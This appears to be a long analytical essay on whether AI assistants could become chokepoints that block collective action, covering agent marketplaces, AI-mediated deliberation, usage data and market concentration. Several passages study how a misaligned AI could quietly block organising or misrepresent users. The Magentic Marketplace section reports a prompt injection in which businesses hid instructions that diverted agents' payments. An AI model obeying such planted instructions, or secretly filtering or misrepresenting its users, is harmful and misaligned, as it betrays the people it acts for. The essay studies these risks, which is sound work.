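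However, the inspection would look for disobedience that hurts the owner. A model that blocked more organising than its owner had ordered would seem overcautious, and a censor might not mind. China has a set of questions that models must answer, which would expose some of this extra blocking, but they cover culture and history. A model could pass them all while failing to deliver invitations to tenants' meetings.

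The two views predict different patterns of blocking. Owners have different enemies, so an American company and a Chinese one would tend to block different things, and people could use one company's assistant to get around the other's restrictions. A fault in an underlying model would appear in every brand that ran on it, regardless of who owned the brand. Even a fault shared across brands would not prove an AI was responsible, because training on filtered Chinese text has already caused models from unconnected companies to leave out some of the same topics.

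Independent audits and a variety of suppliers help against both misaligned AI and abuse by the companies and governments behind it. Better methods of making a model obey help against misalignment but also help a censor, so some people value jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, as insurance. Ball and Hackemann report that view but do not think alignment research should stop. Agent advocates take the company out of the exchange but still rely on the underlying model, so they protect less against misalignment. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent is loyal to its user.

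## The view that AI agents will make coordination easier and harder to block

Both dangers described so far come from somebody using assistants to keep people apart. A third group of writers starts from the fact that people mostly stay apart even when nobody interferes. If Joan's landlord owns buildings in nine cities, she does not know which tenants in the other eight are angry about their rent. Writing to all the tenants would take her weeks, and she could not easily check whether those who promised to withhold the increase had done so. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is making it far easier to find the right people, negotiate with them and enforce what they agree.

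If this view is right, agents would help organisers by making it easier for each person to take part, so people would need less persuading to join. Agents would also give people so many ways to reach one another that blocking one would achieve little. However, nearly all the evidence comes from trading and discussion exercises, where participants face less opposition than strike organisers do.

### Doing without the platform

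*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a hypothetical economy in which every consumer has an assistant agent, every business has a service agent, and the two negotiate in ordinary language. Today, someone who wants a new tax adviser may stay with the old one to avoid explaining her finances again, but an agent could explain them for her.

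Platforms such as Amazon exist partly because people cannot hold a conversation with thousands of sellers. Amazon makes sellers list their goods in a set format and buyers search through its interface, and both sides accept its rankings and fees in return for the match. Agents that can talk freely do not need the set format. A buyer's agent could go straight to the sellers' agents, and no intermediary could rank or exclude sellers.

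Rothschild and colleagues also explain why intermediaries may survive. Agents still have to find one another, and somebody has to check that sellers are genuine and put things right when a deal goes wrong. A traveller, for example, may want insurance and a way to settle disputes. Rothschild and colleagues expect fierce competition between these intermediaries because switching would be easy, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to become harder to leave. Both could be right, because an agent that knows its user's habits makes it easy to change travel companies but hard to change the agent. The chokepoint could therefore move from the platform to the assistant.

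Rothschild and colleagues distinguish *unscripted* communication, in which agents can say anything to each other, from *unrestricted* communication, in which they may talk to any agent. Better models make unscripted communication possible, but unrestricted communication depends on companies allowing it. In March 2025, for example, Meta launched free service agents for businesses, but only users of Meta's platforms could reach these agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* similarly argues that the economic outcome depends on whether agents operate within platforms or across them.

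The open alternative, a "web of agents", would need companies and governments to agree on common standards, so people would have to solve a large coordination problem before they had a tool to help with such problems. An open web could also end up with one dominant directory, and Rothschild and colleagues think businesses would then very likely pay for a higher place in it. This would affect organisers more than shoppers, because a shopper who misses the best restaurant can find another, while tenants who do not appear in each other's searches may never learn that they share a landlord.

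### Introducing people who should know each other

Some supporters of coordination tools have sketched designs they call defence-favoured, which they chose with the risk of abuse in mind and hope will do more to protect society than to help conspirators. One design, *background networking*, is for people who would benefit from meeting but do not know to look for each other.

A user lets a helper read her posts, searches and chatbot history, or tells it what she wants. The helper condenses this into a private profile and asks her about whatever it is least sure of. It then searches a shared registry of what other people want and offer, which reveals only enough about each person to show whether a match is worth pursuing. When the helper finds a promising match, it notifies her or takes the first steps itself. It might find, for example, forty tenants in other cities who have complained about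 her landlord. Easier introductions should help large, scattered groups most, because members of small groups with obvious common interests find each other anyway.

A registry like this could also get around the problem of the missing early joiner, because nobody would have to go first. Granovetter's altered crowd stalled at one rioter, yet if all 100 people had acted together, each would have had 99 companions, which was enough for everybody. (In the earlier notation, F(n) = n at n = 100 as well as at n = 1.) Each person's helper could privately submit a commitment to join if at least a certain number of others do. The registry could then find the largest group in which everyone's condition holds, which here is all 100, and notify them at the same moment.

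This is probably the best argument that agents could make collective action harder to stop, but it requires people to trust the registry. Whoever ran the registry would know how much support each person was waiting for. They could also falsely report that few people had signed up, and outsiders could not easily contradict them.

The designers have not solved the privacy problem either. If the profiles are too open, companies and states can use them for surveillance, and if they are completely sealed, criminals can use them to collude. The designers suggest a filter that controls who sees what, but it would also make it easy to block people. They are unsure whether one central service or many independent ones would be better.

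### Helping a group decide

Once people have found each other, they have to settle on a plan. In *fast facilitation*, an AI mediator speeds this up by holding short private interviews in parallel with anywhere from 3 to 300 people, each at a time that suits them. It maps where they agree and disagree, does some background research, and works out whose answers would be most likely to change this map. It checks a summary with those people, then proposes a next step to the whole group. People approve or complain, and the mediator tries again, taking more rounds over more important decisions.

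*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this using Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the best ones. The members then ranked those themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner and received revised versions.

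In 75 of the groups, one person acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after the machine's mediation, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

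The machine therefore had an effect that exchanging views alone did not. However, the procedure, rather than the machine, may have caused this, since opinions also seemed to converge in the rounds that the human mediator won. Minority views had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements, more than the minorities' average 29 per cent share of the divided groups. When Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, agreement rose again, though opinions on Brexit did not shift. But agreeing with a statement is easier than acting on it, and participants in the experiment did not have to act on what they agreed.

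Some critics think consensus is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that searching for the most agreeable statement may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together, a freedom Habermas himself valued. An organiser might worry, more practically, that the statement most tenants can accept may leave out the demand that made them angry.

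In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let agents deliberate while their users were away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins online discussions on its own, where it submits an opinion, can propose a joint statement and ranks the other proposals. Collective action needs a deadline, but when Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, those that named an actor or a deadline tended to represent participants less well than vaguer ones.

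The agents also wrote similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar wording does not prove that an agent misrepresented anyone, but the opinions may partly reflect the underlying model rather than the people the agents represented. If so, people who relied on such a discussion to learn what their neighbours thought would be partly misled.

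### Agents that trade for people

The case for agents also assumes that they will look further than people have time to. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this at Microsoft in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent might need a restaurant with a certain dish and live music. It searched, questioned the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid. The customer's gain was

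U = V × F − P

where V is what meeting the request is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. For a dish that costs $10 on average, paying $9 at a suitable restaurant gives a gain of $11, and paying $9 at one without live music gives a loss of $9.

When the agents received the three best matches at the start, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search, though the leading companies' models still did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted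 only a few businesses however many they found.

They also hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one. If agents still tend to accept the first offer, delay would be a powerful way to block people. For example, if sixty scheduling agents each accept the first reasonable plan for Thursday evening, a platform could block Joan's invitation by holding it back until they had accepted other plans, without deleting or altering it.

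Outsiders could interfere too. Some businesses in the simulation hid instructions to the customers' agents in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had hidden the instructions.

A newer test used real people and real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, so other people might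 be less keen.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison, and in two of them it gave some people a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not notice the disadvantage, and deals by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

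Both tests are good evidence that agents can find a counterpart and make a deal, but neither shows that they can do so without a central party. In Microsoft's market, every search, message and payment went through one server. Anthropic's agents all ran on Claude and traded in one company's Slack, a workplace messaging service.

### Whether better tools mean deeper dependence

If these tools become as good as their designers hope, people may stop looking for allies in any other way. A local tenants' association, for example, would lose its members to the registry, and the tools would become the kind of chokepoint that optimists expected them to remove.

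People depend less on an AI agent for introductions than for facilitation, because an introduction has to happen only once. After Joan's helper has put her in touch with forty tenants, they can exchange phone numbers and continue without it. Over time they may become the kind of close-knit group that, as Chwe showed, creates common knowledge by itself. But three hundred people can reach a quick decision only because the mediator talks to all of them at once, and without it they would need a very long meeting.

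The designers of the defence-favoured tools accept that a cartel or coup plotters could use them just as tenants could. They expect somebody to build the tools anyway, and would rather start early, while the stakes are low, with as much openness as possible and widespread access. One answer to the worry about misalignment is that many of these tools need models only a little stronger than today's, while effective scheming would need much stronger ones. People could also run older, cheaper models alongside the newest and investigate when their outputs differ. This is sensible for a parliament or a large union, but most individuals will use whatever model their provider supplies, which will often be a recent one.

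Bansal and colleagues want people to keep control of high-stakes decisions. Habermolt has a safeguard of this kind. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting an agent's notes changes only what it writes in future, so users have to find and fix its old opinions one at a time, which takes longer the more the agent has done for them. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a group's decision in ways the people affected can't see.

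Checking an agent's work also uses up the time the agent was meant to save. Joan might do better with a tool that gave her the names and phone numbers of the tenants it found, so she could ring a few and ask whether they were really coming.

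## How much human coordination now passes through AI assistants

Joan can ring those tenants because her telephone works without her agent. The argument about a misaligned AI depends on most people losing the ability to reach others this way, since its second step is that coordination passes through AI intermediaries. At the end of 2026, many people ask assistants for information and help with wording, but far fewer let an assistant make arrangements or payments for them. If every assistant stopped for a day, most messages would probably still go out, and nearly all meetings and payments would go ahead.

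It helps to ask what would happen to each function if assistants were unavailable for a day, because usage figures alone do not measure dependence. An assistant gives *advice* if it informs someone who then acts without it. It is a *convenience* if it does the job but the person could do it another way the same day. It is a *necessary passage* if the message, meeting or payment would not happen without it.

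### Finding things out

ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024 and more than 700 million by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using it by August 2026.

For the 2025 study, a language model sorted about 1.1 million conversations into 24 categories without any person reading them. Requests for information rose from 14 per cent of messages in July 2024 to 24 per cent a year later. Total messages grew more than fivefold over that year, so the number of these requests grew more than eightfold.

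The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, according to Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). The comparison is slightly inexact because the Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. Pew's own report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and about four in ten used them to search. Roughly seven in ten non-users thought it unlikely that they would start within a year.

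Some people who don't use chatbots still get information through AI, because their search engines have added AI summaries above the results. Six in ten adults read these summaries, so at least one adult in ten reads them without using a chatbot.

Chatbots are still a marginal source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news across dozens of countries rose from 7 to 10 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and that only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source. Press Gazette noted that use for news was not rising in the UK or the US. Weekly use of generative AI for any purpose had grown much faster, from 18 to 34 per cent in six countries between 2024 and 2025. In 27 countries, only 4 per cent of people said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, against 19 per cent from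 search engines. But only 9 per cent used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users say they regularly go to the source.

If assistants were unavailable for a day, Joan could look up the rules on rent increases with an ordinary search. Chatterji and colleagues consider ChatGPT a very close substitute for ordinary search, so searching with an assistant mostly counts as advice. Ordinary search is a less independent fallback than it was, since it may also answer with a language model's summary, but it still lists links below the summary.

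### Writing messages and reading them

Requests for help with writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, though their number more than tripled because total use grew. In about two thirds of these requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate, criticise or summarise a text they supply. If ChatGPT stopped working, most people who use it for writing would still have a text they could send, though it might be clumsier. The rest would have to write their own.

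Translation is harder to do without. If Joan knows no Polish and the couple upstairs read only Polish, she needs her invitation translated, although she could use older software or ask a neighbour instead of an AI assistant.

People may depend more on AI assistants the longer they use them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI did not measure whether they had become worse at doing those tasks alone.

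All these studies count what people type into an assistant. They leave out the digests, priority labels and summaries that a mail or messaging program can produce unprompted, for which there are few comparable public figures. This gap is serious because messages can go astray on the recipient's side, as Joan's invitation did in Mr Pike's mailbox. The spread of search summaries suggests that such features can reach most people quickly once a company turns them on by default.

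The day without assistants is also a misleading test here, because secret blocking requires only that messages pass through an assistant, not that people depend on it. If Mr Pike's assistant stopped working, he would see Joan's invitation in his ordinary inbox and might well go to the meeting. He does not depend on the assistant, but it can keep him away for as long as it works. Dependence starts to matter when people learn of the block and look for a way round it.

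### Arranging meetings

There is less evidence about scheduling than about any other function. Chatterji and colleagues used 24 categories, none of which is scheduling, so a request to find a free evening for six people would presumably fall under personal communication, how-to advice or "other".

In data from the payments company Stripe, flights, trips and accommodation made up over 40 per cent of the value of purchases by AI agents in early and mid-November 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Stripe took this as a sign that more people were letting agents arrange their end-of-year travel.

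Booking a trip mostly involves one traveller and an airline, while scheduling a meeting requires several people to agree on a time. Once they have agreed, the time is in their calendars or their memories, and they still have it if an assistant fails. An outage would disrupt only the meetings still being arranged that day, and people could settle most of those by phone or group message. This is an inference from how calendars work, and a good survey could show that it is wrong.

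### Buying and paying

Purchases are the easiest function to measure and also the easiest to exaggerate, because "AI shopping" can mean three different things. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales, distinguishes between shoppers who click through to a shop from an assistant, sales that involve AI at any point, and orders that an agent itself places and pays for. Shoppers delegate the transaction only in the third case.

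Click-throughs from AI services to American shops were 91 per cent higher on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier, and almost fifteen times their 2024 level, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). A click shows where a shop's visitor came from, but in most cases the visitor still decides what to buy and pays for it.

Orders placed by agents have grown faster still, from almost nothing. On the network of shops that Forter monitors for fraud, they reached 197 times their level in the 2025 season. In Stripe's data, agent purchases were at 115 times their 1 September level, a pace worth more than $1 billion a year. Of the people using agents over the sales weekend, 41 per cent were new to it. But $1 billion a year is about $2.7 million a day, and Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday.

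Estimates of the agents' share differ widely:

- Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent, although more than half of shoppers used AI to choose.
- Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the American sales, gives 0.4 per cent of online transactions and 0.2 per cent of their value.
- International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives only an upper limit of 1 per cent for Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

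The two figures from Huxiu fit badly with Forter's finding that the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. If agents place larger orders, their share of the value should be higher than their share of the transactions, so the figures probably describe different sets of shops. The share is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 25. Even if it was 0.4 per cent, people placed 249 of every 250 orders themselves.

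Product announcements are a poor guide to how much activity passes through AI assistants. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy things without leaving ChatGPT, but by March 2026 it was pulling back. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said that month that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT at a third of the rate of shoppers ChatGPT sent to Walmart's website. As late as June, an executive at the payments company Adyen said in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026) that the industry was barely above zero. Much of the growth since then followed Meta's launch of its Muse agent in September, so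 one season's figures may not predict the next.

If the agents had stopped working on Black Friday, most of their customers could have bought the same goods themselves. That week, 80 per cent of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where an agent fills in the same forms as a person.

Retail figures are an imperfect proxy for the money people use to coordinate. They do not cover strike funds, membership dues or five pounds a household for a church hall. This money mostly goes to a treasurer or a friend.

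### When ChatGPT stopped working

ChatGPT had three sizeable failures in the second half of November 2026. On 18 November, users of the free and low-cost Go plans had trouble with conversations for about five hours. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 23 hours and 29 minutes because it also counts a separate delay in cost data that began the day before. On 25 November, errors affected conversations, a coding tool and ChatGPT Work for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

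The third failure, on Cyber Monday, lasted 52 minutes according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 30 November 2026* (2026). APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026) recorded a 25-minute partial outage, which OpenAI classed as major. Americans still spent a record $15.6 billion online that day, half a billion more than Adobe had forecast.

This proves very little, because the errors began at 3:46 p.m. in New York, hours before the evening peak in sales, and affected only some users. Anyone who lost a conversation about shopping could try again that evening or use one of ChatGPT's rivals, which were still running.

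All three outages were partial and lasted less than a day. The incident logs list the broken services but not what users did instead, so they don't show whether any messages went unsent or meetings fell through. Mail and calendar companies could check whether fewer messages and invitations went out during those hours. Until someone does, the outages are weak evidence that people can manage for an afternoon without the most popular assistant, and they don't show whether people could manage for a week without any assistant.

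### At work, in private and in politics

In data OpenAI published in August 2026, people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it, where they mostly asked questions. Work messages fell from 47 per cent of all messages in June 2024 to 27 per cent in June 2025, but their daily number rose from 213 million to 716 million. These figures exclude employer-provided accounts, so they understate use at work.

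About 40 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 concerned writing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) quotes a figure of 39.64 per cent from OpenAI's newer Signals data. Uses vary by assistant. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2 per cent of all ChatGPT messages, and they cite an Anthropic study in which it made up 33 per cent of work-related conversations with Claude.

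Use at work matters to the strong version of the misaligned-AI argument, in which governments and armies come to rely on assistants as heavily as anyone. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38 per cent of employed Americans use chatbots for some tasks at work, so this reliance has begun. But an official who uses an assistant to polish a memo can still send the memo without it, and the surveys do not measure how often an assistant passes on an instruction that no person has read.

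There are no usable figures for political organising. Under the 24 categories, a strike leaflet would count as writing and a question about picketing law as seeking information. The sample also excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of having their messages used for training, so it might well miss careful organisers.

In the Reuters Institute's news survey, 16 per cent of people who place themselves very far to the left and 15 per cent of those very far to the right use chatbots for news each week, compared with 10 per cent of everyone. The institute attributes this partly to their greater interest in news. If such people also start more movements than others do, this is weak evidence that organisers use assistants more than the average person. A block on assistants would then be more likely to affect them, but nobody has tested this.

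A simple example suggests that assistants could begin to matter for organising well before most people use them to read their messages. Suppose that assistants filtered the messages of one person in four, roughly the share of Americans who use chatbots daily. In Granovetter's fragile crowd, where each early joiner waits for the one before, there is only about a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) that none of the first five people after the instigator has their messages filtered. The example exaggerates the present danger, because most daily users do not receive their messages through a chatbot, and a more realistic crowd would often keep growing even if one person did not join.

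On the evidence up to December 2026, none of these functions is a necessary passage for most people:

| Function | How far people delegate it | On a day without assistants | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | About four in ten US adults search with chatbots, and six in ten read AI search summaries (Gottfried and colleagues) | People use ordinary search or ask someone | Advice |
| Following the news | 10 per cent use chatbots weekly, 1 per cent as their main source (Reuters Institute) | People use other news sources | Advice |
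| Writing messages | 24 per cent of ChatGPT messages in July 2025, two thirds of them reworking the user's text (Chatterji and colleagues) | Most messages go out, less polished; some translations do not | Convenience |
| Sorting and summarising messages | Few public figures | People read the originals | Convenience, but blocking needs no dependence |
| Scheduling | Few public figures | Most meetings go ahead | Convenience, by inference |
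| Buying and paying | From one order in 6,150 (Manic) to one in 250 (Huxiu) | Customers use the shop's own pages | Convenience |
| Political organising | No usable figures | Unknown | Not rated |

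## How concentrated the supply of AI assistants has become since 2024

Most people who use AI assistants use one or more of three products: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If they used a dozen unrelated products instead, nobody could easily block them, even if they relied on assistants for all of these tasks. ChatGPT's lead has shrunk since 2024, with most of the gains going to Gemini and Claude. Estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 run from about 45 per cent to more than 90 per cent, because researchers count different things.

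### People, visits and sessions

One way to measure concentration is by each assistant's share of users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which counts unique users across each assistant's app and website, found that ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent, Gemini 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the corresponding monthly user counts as 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Drops Below 50%* (2026) traces the series back to December 2024, when ChatGPT had 65.3 per cent.

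These shares add up to 100 per cent, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini apparently counts once for each. The shares are therefore a poor measure of how many people a company reaches. If everyone in a group of ten uses ChatGPT and five of them also use Gemini, ChatGPT's share is only two thirds, although it reaches the whole group. Using competing services side by side is called multi-homing.

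ChatGPT's share is higher when measured by website visits. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* reports that this share fell from about 76 per cent in June 2025 to 53 per cent in May 2026, while the number of visits stayed roughly flat. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb data over a longer period and shows ChatGPT with 76.5 per cent of visits to seven assistants in February 2025 and 56.6 per cent in October 2026.

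Older figures are harder to compare. In the twelve months from August 2024, ChatGPT received 48.4 per cent of visits to AI tools, according to Voronoi's *ChatGPT captured 48% of all AI tool traffic in 2025 (46.6B visits)*. That is similar to its share of users today, but it is a share of visits to more than 10,500 tools. Ten leading chatbots together received 58.8 per cent, so ChatGPT had about 82 per cent of the visits to those ten.

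Counts of website visits also miss phone apps, where most use takes place. The marketing agency Graphite, which adds app sessions to website visits, estimates that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, or more than 81 per cent (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). No rival reached 10 per cent. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, put ChatGPT's share at 89.4 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, though it covered only five chatbots and left out the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

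ChatGPT can have 46 per cent of users and 81 per cent of sessions partly because its users spend longer with it. They average about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's, according to Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*. Multiplying these minutes by the numbers of users gives ChatGPT about 71 per cent of the time people spend with the three, although it has only 55 per cent of their combined users. (This is a rough calculation, because the minutes may describe app users only.)

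The rest of the gap may come from how visits and sessions are counted. A website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, but app sessions have no such fixed limit. Someone who checks an app five times in half an hour might therefore produce five sessions, while doing the same on the website would produce one visit. Graphite checked the web data against independent records but concedes that it could not do the same for the app data.

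Two other measures of ChatGPT's share moved in opposite directions. According to data from the research firm Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent and that of xAI's Grok from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. But Search Engine Land found that ChatGPT's share of the visits that AI platforms send to other websites rose from about 84 per cent in December 2025 to 92.4 per cent about six months later.

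The referral data also show how much one company's decisions can matter. In November 2025, ChatGPT's referrals to the sites in the sample fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in a month, while referrals from other platforms held steady. Search Engine Land thought a change to the model was the likely cause.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market:

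H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies most of the weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For the shares of users in May 2026, the three largest known terms are

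46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026.

The other 15.6 per cent of the market would add at most about 134 if no other assistant was larger than Claude. For sessions, ChatGPT's 81 per cent share alone gives 81² = 6,561.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is 3.3 based on users and 1.5 based on sessions. The threshold of 1,800 corresponds to between five and six companies.

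| What is counted | ChatGPT's share, earlier | ChatGPT's share, latest | Index, earlier | Index, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of apps and websites (Sensor Tower) | 65.3% (Dec 2024) | 46.4% (May 2026) | At least 4,264 | At least 3,026 |
| App market (Apptopia, in Fortune) | 69.1% (Jan 2025) | 45.3% (Jan 2026) | At least 4,993 | At least 2,918 |
| Website visits (Momentic) | 76.5% (Feb 2025) | 56.6% (Oct 2026) | 6,040 | 3,968 |
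| App and web sessions (Graphite) | 89.4% (late 2025) | Over 81% (Sept 2026) | At least 7,992 | At least 6,561 |
| Visits sent to other sites (Search Engine Land) | 84% (Dec 2025) | 92.4% (mid-2026) | About 7,160 | At least 8,538 |

"At least" marks rows where some companies' shares are missing. Every figure is far above 1,800, so the market is highly concentrated by every measure. Concentration is rising when measured by referrals and falling at different rates by the other measures.

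The fall in concentration may also have stopped. In Momentic's series, the index dropped from 6,352 in May 2025 to 3,839 in April 2026, then rose slightly to 3,918 in July and 3,968 in October. ChatGPT regained some of its share over the summer because most of its rivals lost visits.

Worldwide figures can be misleading for any one campaign, because people mostly organise within a country. Momentic's figures for September 2026 put the index at about 5,030 in the United Kingdom, where ChatGPT had 68.2 per cent of visits, and about 3,960 in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead. Joan and her neighbours are therefore in a more concentrated market than the worldwide figure suggests.

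### Why a weaker leader need not mean less dependence

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together received 83.5 per cent of visits to the seven assistants in February 2025 and 93.0 per cent in October 2026, even though the leading assistant's share fell by 20 percentage points.

That comparison slightly overstates the growth in dependence, because February 2025 was just after the launch of DeepSeek, which briefly had 12.1 per cent. The three largest assistants at the time, which included DeepSeek instead of Claude, had 94.2 per cent. The combined share of the three largest at each date in the series has stayed between 90 and 95 per cent. People depend on three companies about as much as before, but they divide their visits more evenly among them.

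*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team covering 37 countries, not including China, found that visitors to other chatbots' websites almost always use one of the big three (ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude) as well. If one company blocks them, these people can switch to another chatbot they already use, though usually one of the same three.

After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, the rate at which American users uninstalled ChatGPT peaked at about 200 per cent above average in the week of 9 March 2026. Huang reports that many of them appeared to switch to Claude because Anthropic had declined a partnership with the department. Customers could punish one company by leaving, but the group's combined share stayed about the same.

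The index also understates a company's reach once assistants carry messages, because either the sender's assistant or the recipient's can interfere. Suppose that everyone had one assistant for all their messages and chose it independently of their friends. A company with a share s of users would then handle at least one end of

1 − (1 − s)²

of the messages between two people. With ChatGPT's share in December 2024, that is 88 per cent of messages. With its share in May 2026, it is still 71 per cent. The three companies together would handle at least one end of about 98 per cent. Real friends and colleagues often choose the same product, which would lower these figures, and most people do not yet let an assistant handle their messages at all.

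Splitting the market still helps against some threats. A rogue employee at OpenAI, like whoever altered Grok's prompt at xAI, would now reach a smaller share of users than in 2024, but more people, because ChatGPT's audience has grown. The split helps much less if the three models share a fault, or if one government can put pressure on all three companies. All three are American, and DeepSeek is the only non-American assistant among the seven in Momentic's ranking. Companies under American jurisdiction had 96.5 per cent of that market by visits in October 2026.

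### Assistants that the counts leave out

None of these measures covers the whole market. Momentic counts only visits to assistants' own websites, which excludes Meta AI inside Meta's apps. Microsoft's Copilot website gets 0.7 per cent of visits, but most people use Copilot inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365. Gemini's figures likewise omit much of its use on Android phones and in Google's office software. Google reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July 2026, far more than the 662 million Sensor Tower had estimated for May.

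These built-in assistants matter for coordination because they are closer to people's mail and messages than a separate website is. They can also spread without anyone choosing them. Similarweb reports that Meta AI's worldwide app use grew almost as fast as Claude's in the year to May 2026. Meta AI's growth took place inside apps that billions of people already used.

The chatbot figures also omit Google's search summaries. These appear on nearly four in ten American searches, and 95 per cent of ChatGPT users also use Google, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Including the summaries would raise Google's share and probably lower ChatGPT's. The index could then fall because the two shares would be closer, even though the new figures would show people depending on the two more than the current ones do.

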